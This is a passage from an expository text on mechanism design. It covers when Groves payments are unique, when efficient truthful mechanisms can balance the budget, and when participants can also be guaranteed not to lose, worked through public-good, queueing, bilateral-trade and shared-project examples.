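Type x leads to a, but c gives the same total value, so truthfulness requires h(a) ≤ h(c). Type z leads to c, which ties with b, so h(c) ≤ h(b). Type y leads to b, which ties with a, so h(b) ≤ h(a). All three must therefore be equal, so only Groves payments are truthful. This result depends on exact ties and on how the rule breaks them. If x instead leads to c while y and z lead to b, the payment for b can exceed the payment for c by any amount from 1 to 2.

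Chung and Olszewski (2007), in *A non-differentiable approach to revenue equivalence*, study when payments are unique for *every* truthful decision rule, efficient or not. They find that, with finitely many outcomes, uniqueness fails exactly when some price list splits the types into two groups as follows. At the listed prices, everyone in one group must prefer some outcome in a set B₁ to everything in another set B₂ by more than a fixed amount, and everyone in the other group must have the opposite preference by more than that amount. The designer can then raise all the prices in one set slightly without changing anybody's choice. For example, a price of 2 for the good splits the buyers with values 1 and 3 in this way, so the price can rise to 2.5.

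One example of a disconnected type space that cannot be split involves a worker who may do one of two tasks. The first task costs the worker p, which lies between 0 and 1. The second costs d × p, where d is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the worker's ability. On a graph, the possible types form three separate line segments. But with only two outcomes, only the difference between the two costs matters, and it takes every value between −1 and 1. If the second task costs an additional 2d, its range has gaps, and some decision rules no longer have unique payments.

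### Infinitely many outcomes

The proof for connected types fails when there is a continuum of outcomes, such as all possible sizes of a park, because the term h can then change gradually with a participant's type. Holmström gave an example in which this happens even though the types form an interval.

A simple case has the same features. A town wants to put a bench somewhere along a path one kilometre long. One resident has a favourite spot s, measured in kilometres from the start, and loses one unit of money for each kilometre between that spot and the bench. The efficient decision is to put the bench at s, and because nobody else cares where it goes, a Groves mechanism must charge her the same amount wherever s is. But the town could instead charge her half of the s she reports. If she understates s by 0.2, she saves 0.1 in payment and loses 0.2 because the bench is in the wrong place.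 Honesty is still best for her, even though her payment varies with her own type.

The problem arises from a kink in how residents value the bench. The value of a bench at a given spot rises as a resident's favourite spot approaches the bench and falls once the favourite spot has passed it, so the value peaks sharply at exactly the type for which the town chooses that spot. Welfare is zero for every type, so it has no kink.

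Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, gave a condition that rules out such kinks. It applies at each type where welfare has a well-defined slope. If the outcome that is efficient at that type is held fixed while the participant's type varies, the slope of its value just before that type must be no greater than the slope just after. If several numbers describe a type, this must hold in every direction. In the bench example the slope is 1 before and −1 after, so the condition fails.

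The proof extends the one for smooth paths. The total value of the efficient outcome touches welfare from below, so its slope just before the point of contact can't be less than the slope of welfare, and its slope just after can't be greater. Carbajal's condition requires the opposite order. Both orders can hold only if all the slopes are equal, and the earlier argument then applies. The condition allows smooth values and convex ones, whose kinks always bend upwards. The theorem also needs an open and connected type space and a common limit on how fast values can change. Yoon extends the theorem to groups that make a decision in every period while their types change over time.

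Carbajal presents the condition as both necessary and sufficient. But in Yoon's restatement, a single tie can violate the condition without destroying uniqueness. Suppose the town can only put the bench at 0.5 or do without it, and having no bench is worth zero to everybody. The town provides the bench only if the resident's favourite spot is exactly 0.5, where the two options tie. The bench's value peaks at that type, so the condition fails. But the resident at 0.5 would refuse to pay more for the bench than for no bench, and residents arbitrarily close to 0.5 would ask for the bench if it cost any less than no bench. The two payments must therefore be equal, as in a Groves mechanism. This doesn't affect the theorem's use in impossibility proofs, which need only the sufficient direction.

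### When the others' types reveal which group one belongs to

All these arguments fix the others' types and vary only participant i's. They therefore require only that, for each combination of the others' types, the set of types i could have is connected. Prasad and colleagues state the uniqueness theorem in this form and observe that the standard proof works unchanged.

The difference matters in their auction of an item of unknown quality. Suppose all bidders value it at between 95 and 105 if it is good, and at between 5 and 15 if it is bad. Each bidder's possible values form two separate intervals, so a theorem that requires each participant's type space to be connected does not apply. But if the other bids are 97 and 102, the remaining bidder's value must lie in the single interval between 95 and 105. Groves payments are therefore the only efficient truthful ones, at least under Prasad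 and colleagues' definition of truthfulness, which compares honesty only with lies that produce an admissible profile. The free term can still differ greatly between good and bad items, because the other bids show which kind is for sale.

Other kinds of knowledge leave a gap among a bidder's possible types that the other bidders' types do not close. An auctioneer may know that a developer will bid more than $10 million for building rights in either San Francisco or New York, but not both, without knowing which. The auctioneer may also know that a bidder values a package of items at either nothing or at least $5 million. Or auction software may accept bids only in fixed steps, as the US Federal Communications Commission tried with "click-box" bidding to stop bidders from signalling to each other through the exact amounts. In such cases the theorem does not guarantee that Groves payments are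 the only truthful ones, and Prasad and colleagues show that other payments can sometimes raise more revenue without making any bidder worse off than staying out.

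## When can the payments of a Groves mechanism sum to zero?

The designer of a Groves mechanism can balance the budget only by choosing suitable free terms. By the budget identity, the payments sum to zero at every profile if and only if

h₁(v₋₁) + h₂(v₋₂) + … + hₙ(v₋ₙ) = (n − 1)W(v).

If every combination of individually possible types is admissible and nobody can stay out, the budget can therefore balance if and only if (n − 1)W can be written as a sum of n terms, each of which does not depend on a different participant's type.

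For the payments to sum to zero in the trading example, the buyer's free terms β₀ and β₂ and the seller's free terms σ₁ and σ₃ must satisfy one equation at each of the four profiles. Adding the equations for (1,0) and (3,2) gives β₀ + β₂ + σ₁ + σ₃ = 1 + 1 = 2. Adding the equations for (3,0) and (1,2) gives 3 + 0 = 3 for the same sum. The sum can't equal both 2 and 3, so no Groves mechanism balances the budget here.

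This rules out only Groves payments. Each trader has only two types, so some other payments are also truthful, and some of those sum to zero. For example, the mechanism could require the buyer to pay the seller 1.5 whenever trade is efficient, although a buyer with value 1 or a seller with cost 2 would then lose 0.5 by trading.

### A test that needs only welfare

The same calculation works for any number n of participants. Choosing two types, sᵢ and tᵢ, for each participant i gives 2ⁿ profiles. A profile gets a plus sign if an even number of participants have their t type, and a minus sign otherwise. The *alternating sum* adds up the values of W at these profiles with these signs. Groves payments can balance the budget if and only if this sum is zero for every choice of two types per participant.

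Suppose first that the budget balances, so that (n − 1)W is a sum of free terms. For each participant i, the profiles form pairs that differ only in i's type. Participant i's free term has the same value at both profiles in a pair, and the sum counts it once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every free term therefore cancels, so the whole sum is zero.

For the other direction, choose any reference profile r. Given a profile v, apply the test with sᵢ = rᵢ and tᵢ = vᵢ. Since the sum is zero, W(v) equals a combination of the other terms. With three participants,

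W(v₁,v₂,v₃) = W(r₁,v₂,v₃) + W(v₁,r₂,v₃) + W(v₁,v₂,r₃) − W(r₁,r₂,v₃) − W(r₁,v₂,r₃) − W(v₁,r₂,r₃) + W(r₁,r₂,r₃).

Each term on the right has a reference type in place of at least one participant's type, so it does not depend on that participant's actual type. If we assign each term to one such participant, add up each participant's terms and multiply each sum by n − 1, we get free terms that balance the budget. This half of the proof uses welfare at every combination of types, so it can fail when some combinations are not admissible.

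With two participants, the budget can balance only if a change in one person's type changes welfare by the same amount whatever the other's type is. The trading example fails this condition because raising the buyer's value from 1 to 3 adds 2 to welfare if the seller's cost is 0, but only 1 if the cost is 2. With three participants, the types of any two may interact in this way, but the strength of their interaction must not depend on the third person's type. In general, welfare must contain no interaction that involves the types of all n participants at once.

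Mark Walker proved that the alternating sums must be zero. *Incomplete Information and Multiple Machine Queueing Problems* (Mitra, 2001) derives this result in a few lines. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* contains a similar test for symmetric rules that allocate a single object, whether or not they are efficient.

If no Groves mechanism has payments that sum to zero on a type space, none will on a larger one, because the profiles that caused the failure are still there. Suppose the buyer's value can be anything from 1 to 3 and the seller's cost anything from 0 to 2. The four original profiles still give −1. Holmström showed that only Groves mechanisms are efficient and truthful when the type spaces are intervals, as they are here. The price of 1.5 therefore no longer works, and no efficient, truthful mechanism has payments that sum to zero.

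### Why unrestricted types always fail

Suppose n people must decide whether to go ahead with a project, and each person's net value is either 1 or −(n − 1). If everyone's net value is 1, the project goes ahead and welfare is n. If even one person has the negative value, the total is at most (n − 1) − (n − 1) = 0, so welfare is 0. Only one of the 2ⁿ terms in the alternating sum is nonzero, so the sum can't be zero. With three people, for example, the possible net values are 1 and −2, and welfare is 3 if all three favour the project and 0 otherwise.

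An unrestricted type space contains these types. If outcomes other than going ahead or not are possible, it also contains versions of these types that put a very low value on all those outcomes. Since only Groves mechanisms are efficient and truthful on an unrestricted type space, no efficient truthful mechanism can balance the budget there. This is Green and Laffont's impossibility theorem. Leonid Hurwicz and Walker found different proofs of it.

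Knowing that the stakes are small does not make it easier for the payments to sum to zero, because dividing all the net values by a million does not change the argument. In *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, Nath and Sandholm (2016) study types whose values for the outcomes may be any numbers in a bounded open interval around zero. If a mechanism for these types uses no lotteries, treats all outcomes alike, and is truthful and exactly balanced, it must ignore at least one participant's report when it chooses the outcome, so it can't be efficient.

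The theorem also applies when heirs want to auction a single object among themselves and share the proceeds. Welfare is then the highest value that any heir puts on the object. Suppose each heir's value can be either L or a larger number H. Welfare is L if every heir has the low value and H at every other profile, so the alternating sum is L − H. This isn't zero, so if the object always goes to the heir who values it most and honesty is always best, the heirs' payments can't sum to zero at every profile.

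Wasting the surplus can be worse than making some wrong decisions. Mitra cites a simple 1977 model by Groves and John Ledyard in which majority voting may leave everyone better off than a Groves mechanism. Another way to avoid the surplus is to require truthfulness only in expectation, as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's balanced mechanism does. Novikov notes that Kenneth Arrow constructed this mechanism independently.

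### When the decision is a quantity

Many public decisions concern an amount, such as the size of a park, and not a choice between yes and no. Suppose that a single number θᵢ describes each participant's type, that it can lie anywhere in an interval, and that welfare varies smoothly with these numbers. Divide the alternating sum by the product of the differences tᵢ − sᵢ and let these differences shrink. Apart from its sign, the result is the rate at which welfare responds to all the types jointly, and the test becomes

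∂ⁿW / ∂θ₁∂θ₂…∂θₙ = 0

at every profile. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, state the condition in terms of the participants' values vⱼ and the efficient quantity x:

Σⱼ ∂ⁿ⁻¹/∂θ₋ⱼ [ (∂vⱼ/∂x)(∂x/∂θⱼ) ] = 0.

The symbol before the bracket means differentiating once with respect to every type except θⱼ. The bracket contains the rate at which participant j's payment changes with j's own report. Truthfulness determines this rate, because if j changes an honest report slightly, the change in payment must exactly offset what j gains from the change in quantity. The left-hand side equals −(n − 1) times the derivative of W above, so the two conditions are equivalent. With Laffont and Maskin's version, a designer can check whether balance is possible without first constructing the payments.

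With two participants, the condition almost always fails. Since x is efficient, a tiny change in x has no first-order effect on total value. When θ₁ rises slightly, welfare therefore changes only through participant 1's own value for the current quantity, at the rate ∂v₁/∂θ₁. This rate depends on θ₂ only through x. Working out how, and using the fact that x is efficient, gives

∂²W/∂θ₁∂θ₂ = −C × (∂x/∂θ₁) × (∂x/∂θ₂),

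where C is the second derivative of total value with respect to x. At a typical peak, total value curves downwards and C is negative. If each person can always shift the quantity by changing his or her report, none of the three factors is zero, and the budget can't balance. Laffont and Maskin prove this for two people under exactly these assumptions. They also point out a trivial exception. If everybody always agrees on the best quantity, the designer can choose it without asking anyone or charging anything.

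According to Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, any truthful mechanism in a broad class of problems gives nonoptimal results "virtually everywhere", not just at a few unusual profiles. A result is optimal here if the decision is efficient and no money is wasted.

The derivative condition helps to explain why. Suppose the derivative of W is not zero and the free terms vary continuously. If the budget balanced throughout a small region of profiles, the derivative would be zero there. So every region contains profiles at which money is left over or missing. By continuity, the budget also fails to balance at all profiles close enough to these.

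This reasoning does not apply to yes-or-no projects, because small changes in types usually leave the decision unchanged. If three people's net values are 5, 5 and −2, nobody is pivotal, so the pivot rule collects nothing. The same is true at all nearby profiles.

*On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker, 1990) extends the result to economies in which people only exchange goods. The theorem covers all continuous truthful mechanisms unless the participants can be divided into groups whose interests never conflict.

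Two pairs of neighbours show why separate groups are an exception in the Groves setting. Each pair has to decide on a fence, and neither cares about the other's fence, so total welfare is the sum of one part that depends only on the first pair's types and another that depends only on the second pair's. Each pair can run its own Groves mechanism and give any surplus to the other pair, or have the other pair cover any deficit. Nobody's report affects the money he or she receives or pays because of the other fence, so honesty is still best. Balance is sometimes possible even when participants' interests conflict.

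### A public good for three people

Ana, Ben and Carla want to plant a shared garden of size x. Each of them values it at θᵢx − x²/2, where x²/2 is that person's share of the upkeep. Person i's favourite size is then θᵢ. For n people, total value is (Σθ)x − nx²/2, which is largest when x is the average of the θs. Substituting this size gives

W = (Σθ)²/(2n).

Expanding the square produces terms that each involve one or two people's types. If there are three or more people, every term leaves out at least one person's type, so the budget can balance. If there are only two, W contains the term θ₁θ₂/2, which involves both types, so the budget can't balance. Laffont and Maskin credit Groves and Loeb's *Incentives and public inputs* (1975) with discovering balanced payments for this class of values.

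For three people, the free terms must add up to 2W = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)²/3. One solution is

hᵢ = (θⱼ² + θₖ²)/6 + (2/3)θⱼθₖ,

where j and k are the other two people. Each square appears in two free terms, which gives it a total weight of 1/3, and each product appears once with a weight of 2/3, exactly as in 2W. If the θs are 1, 2 and 3, the garden has size 2 and the payments are as follows:

| Person | θ | Value of the garden | Others' total value | Free term | Payment | Utility |
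|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 6 | 37/6 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11/3 | −1/3 | 7/3 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 | 2 | 13/6 | 1/6 | 23/6 |

The payments sum to zero, but Ana would have been better off with no garden and no payment. She still can't gain by lying. If she claims her θ is 0, the garden shrinks to 5/3, which raises its value to her from 0 to 5/18. But her payment rises from 1/6 to 11/18, so she ends up with −1/3 instead of −1/6.

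Rearranging the formula shows where the money comes from and where it goes:

pᵢ = (1/9) × (θᵢ − average of θⱼ and θₖ)² − (1/12) × (θⱼ − θₖ)².

In the formula, the squared distance between i and the average of the others, divided by 9, is what i would pay under the pivot rule. In the example, Ana would pay 1/4, Ben nothing and Carla 1/4, leaving a surplus of 1/2. The part of the formula after the minus sign is a refund, which is 1/12 for Ana, 1/3 for Ben and 1/12 for Carla. Ben gets the most because Ana and Carla disagree the most. The surplus is a sum of amounts that each depend on the disagreement between two people, and each amount is refunded to the third person, who has no influence on it. This doesn't work with only two people, because there is no third person to receive the money.

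Exact balance also protects against a lie by the whole group. Together, the participants get the total value of the outcome minus their total payments. If the payments always sum to zero, the group gets exactly the total value, which honesty already makes as large as possible. Laffont and Maskin also show the converse: if the whole group can never gain by lying, the payments must sum to a constant, which the designer can set to zero. Smaller groups can still gain. If Ana and Ben both claim a θ of 1.5, the garden stays at size 2, but they no longer appear to disagree. Carla therefore loses her refund and pays 1/4 instead of 1/6, so Ana and Ben together gain 1/12. Under Laffont and Maskin's assumptions, no efficient mechanism can make honesty best both for individuals and for every pair.

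In the garden example, welfare depends only on the sum of the types. Whenever this is true, the derivative in the test is the nth derivative of welfare with respect to that sum, which is zero everywhere only if welfare is a polynomial of degree less than n in the sum. Values of the form θᵢ log x − x fail the test for any number of people, because none of the required derivatives is ever zero. Laffont and Maskin list several families that fail and conjecture that the quadratic case is the only nontrivial one that passes.

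The conjecture is too strong. Suppose each person i values size x at θᵢx − (2/3)x^(3/2), with every θᵢ positive. The efficient size is then the square of the average θ, and welfare at that size is (Σθ)³/(3n²), where n is the number of people. Because welfare is cubic in the θs, four or more people can balance the budget, but three can't. Mitra notes that Guoqiang Tian (1996) and Liu and Tian (1999) generalized Groves and Loeb's result.

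### Queues and sequences of jobs

Ana, Ben and Carla now need the same machine. Each has a job that takes one hour, and waiting costs them 6, 3 and 1 per hour respectively. These costs are private information. The efficient order is Ana, Ben, Carla, since those with higher waiting costs should go first. Ben then waits one hour at a cost of 3 and Carla waits two hours at a cost of 2, so the total waiting cost is 5.

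This cost is also a sum over pairs of people. In each pair, one person waits an hour for the other's job, and in the efficient order that is the person with the lower waiting cost. Ana and Ben contribute 3, Ana and Carla 1, and Ben and Carla 1. Welfare is again a sum of terms that each depend on at most two of the three types.

Under the pivot rule, each person pays for the delay they cause to those behind them. Ana pays 4, Ben pays 1 and Carla pays nothing, for a total of 5. The payment for one person delaying another can then go to the third person. Carla receives 3, and Ana and Ben receive 1 each. After these refunds, Ana pays 3, Ben pays nothing and Carla receives 3. With more people, everyone outside a pair can share that pair's payment equally. Economists call this the symmetrically balanced rule. Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami (2015) characterize it in *A characterization of the symmetrically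 balanced VCG rule in the queueing problem* using efficiency, a balanced budget, equal treatment of equal people, and a few further conditions, including a weaker version of truthfulness.

In Suijs's sequencing problem, jobs can differ in length. Everyone knows the lengths, but only each job's owner knows what an hour of waiting costs them. If i goes before j, j loses their hourly cost times the length of i's job. Serving people in descending order of hourly cost divided by job length minimizes this loss for every pair at once. Welfare is again a sum of terms that each depend on only two participants' costs, so the budget can balance when there are three or more participants.

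Suijs found that these balanced payments are not individually rational. In the queue example, suppose the three were already in line with Ben at the front. He would not have had to wait, but under the mechanism he waits an hour at a cost of 3 and gets no compensation. If staying out instead meant not using the machine at all, and using it were worth more than 3 to each of them, nobody would lose. Mitra (2001), in *Mechanism design in queueing problems*, finds that a fairly large class of waiting costs allows a balanced budget, and that some of these problems also allow individual rationality. But Kayi and Ramaekers, who had an earlier positive result for queues without an exit option, reach an impossibility result once people can leave.

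In the garden, the queue and the two fences, each part of the surplus depends on only some of the participants, so the mechanism can give it to someone whose report does not affect it. This is no longer true of the queue if there is a second machine. With two machines and three people, only one person has to wait, and it is efficient to choose the person with the lowest cost, so the total cost is the lowest of the three. If each person's cost can be 0 or 1, the total cost is 1 only when all three costs are 1, so the alternating sum is not zero.

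Mitra's paper on multiple machines shows that balance is impossible whenever the number of machines is even, however the cost of waiting grows with time. It is also impossible if the machines can finish all the jobs in two rounds. In other cases, adding a single job can make balance impossible. Suppose there are three machines, each job takes an hour, and every hour of waiting costs a person the same amount. With nine jobs, Mitra's condition gives the three rounds the weights 21, −42 and 21. Multiplying each weight by its round number and adding the results gives 21 × 1 − 42 × 2 + 21 × 3 = 0, so the budget can balance. With a tenth job, there are four rounds, with weights 28, −84, 57 and −1. The sum is 28 × 1 − 84 × 2 + 57 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 27, so balance is impossible.

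## When can participants also be guaranteed not to lose?

In the garden example the payments sum to zero, but Ana loses by taking part and would stay out if she could. The designer could keep her in by lowering her free term, but then somebody else would have to supply the money. The designer can keep everybody in only if there is enough money, which depends on the most the mechanism can charge each person before some type of that person would prefer to leave.

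### The weakest type sets the limit

Under a Groves mechanism, an honest participant i ends up with W(v) − hᵢ(v₋ᵢ). Let oᵢ(vᵢ) be what a participant of type vᵢ gets by staying out. Taking part never makes i worse off if

W(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) ≥ oᵢ(vᵢ)

for every type vᵢ that i could have. Since the free term can't depend on i's own type, a single number has to satisfy this inequality for all of i's types at once. The free term can therefore be at most

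mᵢ(v₋ᵢ) = the lowest value of W(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − oᵢ(vᵢ) over all of i's types.

The type that gives this lowest value is i's *weakest type*, and it may vary with the others' types.

The *weakest-type mechanism* sets every free term at its upper limit, hᵢ = mᵢ. A higher free term means a higher payment, so for given decisions each participant pays at least as much at every profile as under any other individually rational Groves mechanism. Krishna and Perry introduced the idea, although their main theorems concern average payments. In *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information*, Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm (2023) adapted it to a designer who knows which types are possible but not how likely they are. In *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget*, Kinoshita, Osogami and Miyaguchi (2024) arrived at the same payments by looking for the Groves mechanism that needs the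 smallest subsidy.

The pivot rule sets a participant's charge by comparing the outcome when she is present with the outcome when she is absent. The weakest-type mechanism instead compares the outcome under her actual type with the outcome under her weakest type. In the auction with values 10, 7 and 4, the winner pays 7 under the pivot rule. If the designer knows that her value is at least 8, the weakest-type mechanism charges her 8, and she still can't end up worse off.

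The value of the outside option has to be subtracted from welfare before one looks for the lowest value. Krishna and Perry count a good that the seller keeps as part of his utility, so a seller who values the good at 2 gets 2 by staying out. If the buyer values the good at 3, welfare is 3 whether the seller values it at 0 or at 2. Subtracting what the seller gets by staying out leaves 3 if he values the good at 0 and 1 if he values it at 2. The weakest seller is the one who values the good at 2, because he has the least to gain from a sale.

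By the budget identity, the weakest-type mechanism has no deficit if and only if

m₁(v₋₁) + m₂(v₋₂) + … + mₙ(v₋ₙ) ≥ (n − 1)W(v)

at every admissible profile. If this inequality fails at even one profile, no individually rational Groves mechanism can avoid a deficit there, because none has larger free terms.

Each participant's utility is at least W(v) − mᵢ(v₋ᵢ), and the inequality holds exactly when these amounts add up to no more than W(v). If staying out is worth zero, this amount is what i adds to welfare compared with i's weakest type. Economists call it an *information rent*, since i receives it only because the designer can't tell i apart from the weakest type.

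For connected type spaces and finitely many outcomes, the test is conclusive for all mechanisms, because only Groves mechanisms are efficient and truthful there. In Prasad and colleagues' version of the result, no efficient, truthful and individually rational payment rule charges anybody more than the weakest-type mechanism does. When there are gaps between types, a mechanism outside the Groves class may still work even if the test fails.

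Computing mᵢ is usually manageable. Balcan and colleagues formulate it as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Its variables are i's type and a number that must be at least as large as the total value of every outcome, and the goal is to make that number as small as possible. This requires one inequality per outcome, which is too many to list in an auction of many different items, so there they solve the program by repeatedly calling a routine that finds efficient allocations.

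As Kinoshita and colleagues note, the pivot rule meets every requirement when no outcome is worth less than zero to anybody and staying out is worth zero. The rule never pays anybody, so there is no deficit. Nobody loses either. Welfare is at least the total value, including i's, of the outcome that the others like best, so after paying the pivot charge, i keeps at least i's own value for that outcome, and that value is not negative. This large class of problems includes auctions in which the original owner is not a participant. It excludes problems in which a seller has to give up a good or a citizen has to help pay for a project.

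### What exact balance adds

If the weakest-type mechanism collects more than it pays out, exact balance requires returning the difference by lowering the free terms. The reduction for participant i can't be negative, because mᵢ is already the upper limit, and it can't depend on i's own type. Exact balance is therefore possible only if the surplus is a sum of n nonnegative amounts, one for each participant, with participant i's amount independent of i's type.

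Suppose heirs auction an object among themselves. If staying out means giving up any claim to the object, the pivot rule never runs a deficit and no heir ever loses. But no Groves mechanism for this problem has payments that always sum to zero, whether or not the heirs can stay out.

Nakamura describes the gap by what the designer needs to know about the total gain from leaving the status quo. Suppose two landowners are negotiating a boundary, and some settlement would benefit them overall. The designer can avoid a deficit without making either landowner worse off if the designer knows that the gain from the best settlement lies between r/2 and r, for a known amount r. His corresponding condition for exact balance is that the designer knows the gain exactly, and he proves that this condition can't be relaxed by treating different positive gains alike.

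Sometimes exact balance asks for nothing extra. In the garden example, suppose each person's θ can be anything from a to b, where a is positive. The weakest type is a, so

mᵢ = (a + θⱼ + θₖ)²/6.

The balanced free terms found earlier were (θⱼ² + θₖ²)/6 + (2/3)θⱼθₖ. The limit on them is hardest to meet when both of the other people have θ = b, which makes the terms equal b². So nobody ever loses if b² ≤ (a + 2b)²/6, or equivalently if a is at least about 0.45b. If a is smaller, the no-deficit test fails when all three people have θ = b, so the guarantee is impossible even for a mechanism that may keep a surplus.

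Ana lost when the θs were 1, 2 and 3. If the designer must allow for any θ between 1 and 3, somebody will lose at some profile or an outsider will have to pay. If every θ is known to lie between 1.5 and 3, the same payment formula balances the budget and leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a garden.

### One buyer and one seller

In the trading example, the buyer's value is 1 or 3, the seller's cost is 0 or 2, and staying out is worth zero to both. The weakest buyer has a value of 1, and the weakest seller a cost of 2. The buyer's free term can therefore be at most W(1,0) = 1 when the seller's cost is 0, and the seller's can be at most W(3,2) = 1 when the buyer's value is 3. When the value is 3 and the cost is 0, these limits add up to 2, but welfare is 3, so there is a deficit of at least 1.

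| Profile | Limit for buyer + limit for seller | Welfare | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 + 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (3,0) | 1 + 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (3,2) | 0 + 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1,2) | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is better than the version in which the seller takes his good with him if he leaves, which has a deficit of 3 at (3,0). Could an efficient, truthful mechanism outside the Groves family avoid the deficit?

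It could not, and we can prove this without a formula for the payments. Suppose the seller's cost is 0. Trade is then efficient whether the buyer's value is 1 or 3. She must pay the same price in both cases, because otherwise she would report whichever value made the good cheaper. A buyer with a value of 1 will pay at most 1, so a buyer with a value of 3 also pays at most 1.

Now suppose the buyer's value is 3. Trade is efficient whether the seller's cost is 0 or 2, so the seller must receive the same amount in both cases. A seller with a cost of 2 needs at least 2, so a seller with a cost of 0 also receives at least 2. At (3,0) the buyer pays at most 1, so someone else must supply at least 1 under any payment rule.

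Osogami, Wasserkrug and Shamash (2022), in *Mechanism Learning for Trading Networks*, prove a general version of this for a single possible trade. They make two assumptions:

- Trade would destroy value if the buyer had her lowest possible value and the seller had his highest possible cost.
- Every type of either trader could gain from trade with *some* type of the other.

No efficient, truthful and individually rational mechanism can then avoid a deficit. The proof is the same as above, with general numbers in place of 1 and 2. When the buyer with the highest value meets the seller with the lowest cost, the subsidy must be at least the highest possible cost minus the lowest possible value. The theorem does not depend on probabilities, and it holds for finite type spaces.

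If trade never destroys value, the traders can always trade at a fixed price between the highest cost and the lowest value. The other assumption excludes common cases. In the example with the ownership reversed, a buyer who values the good at 0 never trades, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a price of 1.5 works. Osogami and colleagues set such cases aside, arguing that somebody who can never add value should not be in the network. But ordinary markets include many people who might turn out not to want the good at any price a seller would accept, and the designer can't exclude them in advance without knowing their types.

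The reversed example works because there is a gap between the types. Suppose instead that the owner's value can be anything from 1 to 3 and the buyer's anything from 0 to 2. If the owner values the good at 1 and the buyer values it at 1.2, they should trade, but the buyer will refuse to pay 1.5.

The weakest-type mechanism shows what happens with intervals in general. Let c be the seller's cost and v the buyer's value. When they trade,

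- the buyer pays c or her own lowest possible value, whichever is *larger*;
- the seller receives v or his own highest possible cost, whichever is *smaller*.

Suppose the buyer's lowest possible value is below the seller's highest possible cost. Then the seller receives more than the buyer pays in every trade that creates a gain, unless the buyer has her lowest value or the seller has his highest cost. Nearly every worthwhile trade therefore needs a subsidy. Only Groves mechanisms are efficient and truthful when the possible values and costs form intervals, so no other design with both properties is available to avoid the subsidy.

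With intervals of types on both sides, only two situations remain in which the requirements are compatible. Either the buyer's lowest value is at least as high as the seller's highest cost, so that a single price suits every type, or the buyer's highest value is no higher than the seller's lowest cost, so that there is never anything to gain from trade. (If the designer knows one trader's type exactly, the problem disappears. A price equal to a known cost, for example, leads to trade exactly when trade is worthwhile.)

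A second argument applies to mechanisms that balance exactly. *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) points out that, for one buyer and one seller, every truthful, individually rational and exactly balanced mechanism without lotteries is a posted price. Such a fixed price prevents some worthwhile trades unless it is acceptable to everybody who should trade. The weakest-type calculation also rules out mechanisms in which the buyer sometimes pays more than the seller receives.

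The subsidy can be as large as the gain from trade. If value and cost can both be anything from 0 to 1, the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value, so the deficit equals the gain, which can be as high as 1. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, calculate that the deficit averages 1/6 if value and cost are independent and all numbers are equally likely. They also show that the designer can reduce the worst deficit to 1/4, without changing the average, if each trader only needs to expect not to lose.

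### A project that costs 100

Two citizens are considering a project that costs 100. Each values it at some amount from 0 to 100, and it should go ahead if the two values add up to at least 100. A citizen who stays out pays nothing and gets nothing. This assumption makes the test easier to pass, because staying out would be more attractive if she could still use the finished project without paying.

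Suppose each of the two citizens values the project at 80 and it costs 100. Welfare is then 160 − 100 = 60. If either citizen valued it at 0 instead, the project would not go ahead and welfare would be 0, so both free terms can be at most 0 if neither citizen is to lose. The deficit is therefore at least 60.

Each citizen pays 20, which leaves 60 of the cost uncovered. The mechanism can't charge them more. When one citizen values the project at 80, it should go ahead even if the other values it at only 20, and a citizen who values it at 20 will not pay more than that. A citizen who values it at 80 could claim to value it at only 20, so she will not pay more than 20 either.

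The problem can be worse in larger groups. Suppose ten citizens each value the project at 20 but might have valued it at 0. Any nine of their values add up to 180, so the project would go ahead whatever the tenth citizen reported. No citizen has to contribute anything, and the project's entire cost of 100 is left uncovered.

Some models avoid this difficulty by assuming that the money for the project is already available. In *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026), each participant holds an equal share of the cost and keeps it if the project does not go ahead. With two citizens, each holds 50. No outcome is worth less than zero to anybody, so if a citizen who leaves forfeits her 50, the pivot rule has no deficit and nobody does worse by taking part than by leaving. But suppose one citizen values the project at 20 and the other values it at 100.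 The project goes ahead, and the first citizen gets something worth 20 to her instead of keeping 50 in cash. If citizens could leave with their money, each would have an outside option of 50, and the deficit when both value the project at 80 would again be 60. So whether the mechanism can make anybody worse off depends on whether citizens who leave can keep their money.

The designer may also know something about the citizens' values. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a homeowners' association that wants to build a swimming pool and estimates that a family with children would contribute at least $300 if the pool were within a block of its house. Suppose the designer of the 100-unit project knows that each citizen values it at L or more. Each citizen's largest possible contribution is then L or the amount that the other citizen's value leaves uncovered, whichever is larger. If both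 value the project at 80, this gives:

| Lowest possible value L | Largest contribution from each | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 49 | 49 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

If L is at least 50, the project is always worthwhile. The designer can build it without asking citizens for their values and charge each of them 50, which balances the budget and leaves nobody worse off. For any L below 50, an efficient, truthful and individually rational mechanism needs a subsidy at some profiles. For example, when both citizens value the project at 80, raising L from 0 to 20 does not change the subsidy, and raising L from 20 to 49 makes the subsidy much smaller but does not eliminate it.

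Knowing that values can't be very high doesn't help much either. A range of 50 to 100 works, but a range of 40 to 60 fails, even though the designer then knows far more about the values, because two citizens who value the project at 60 would each contribute at most 40. The result depends on whether the range extends to both sides of 50. If all values are 50 or less, the project never creates a gain and the designer can drop it.

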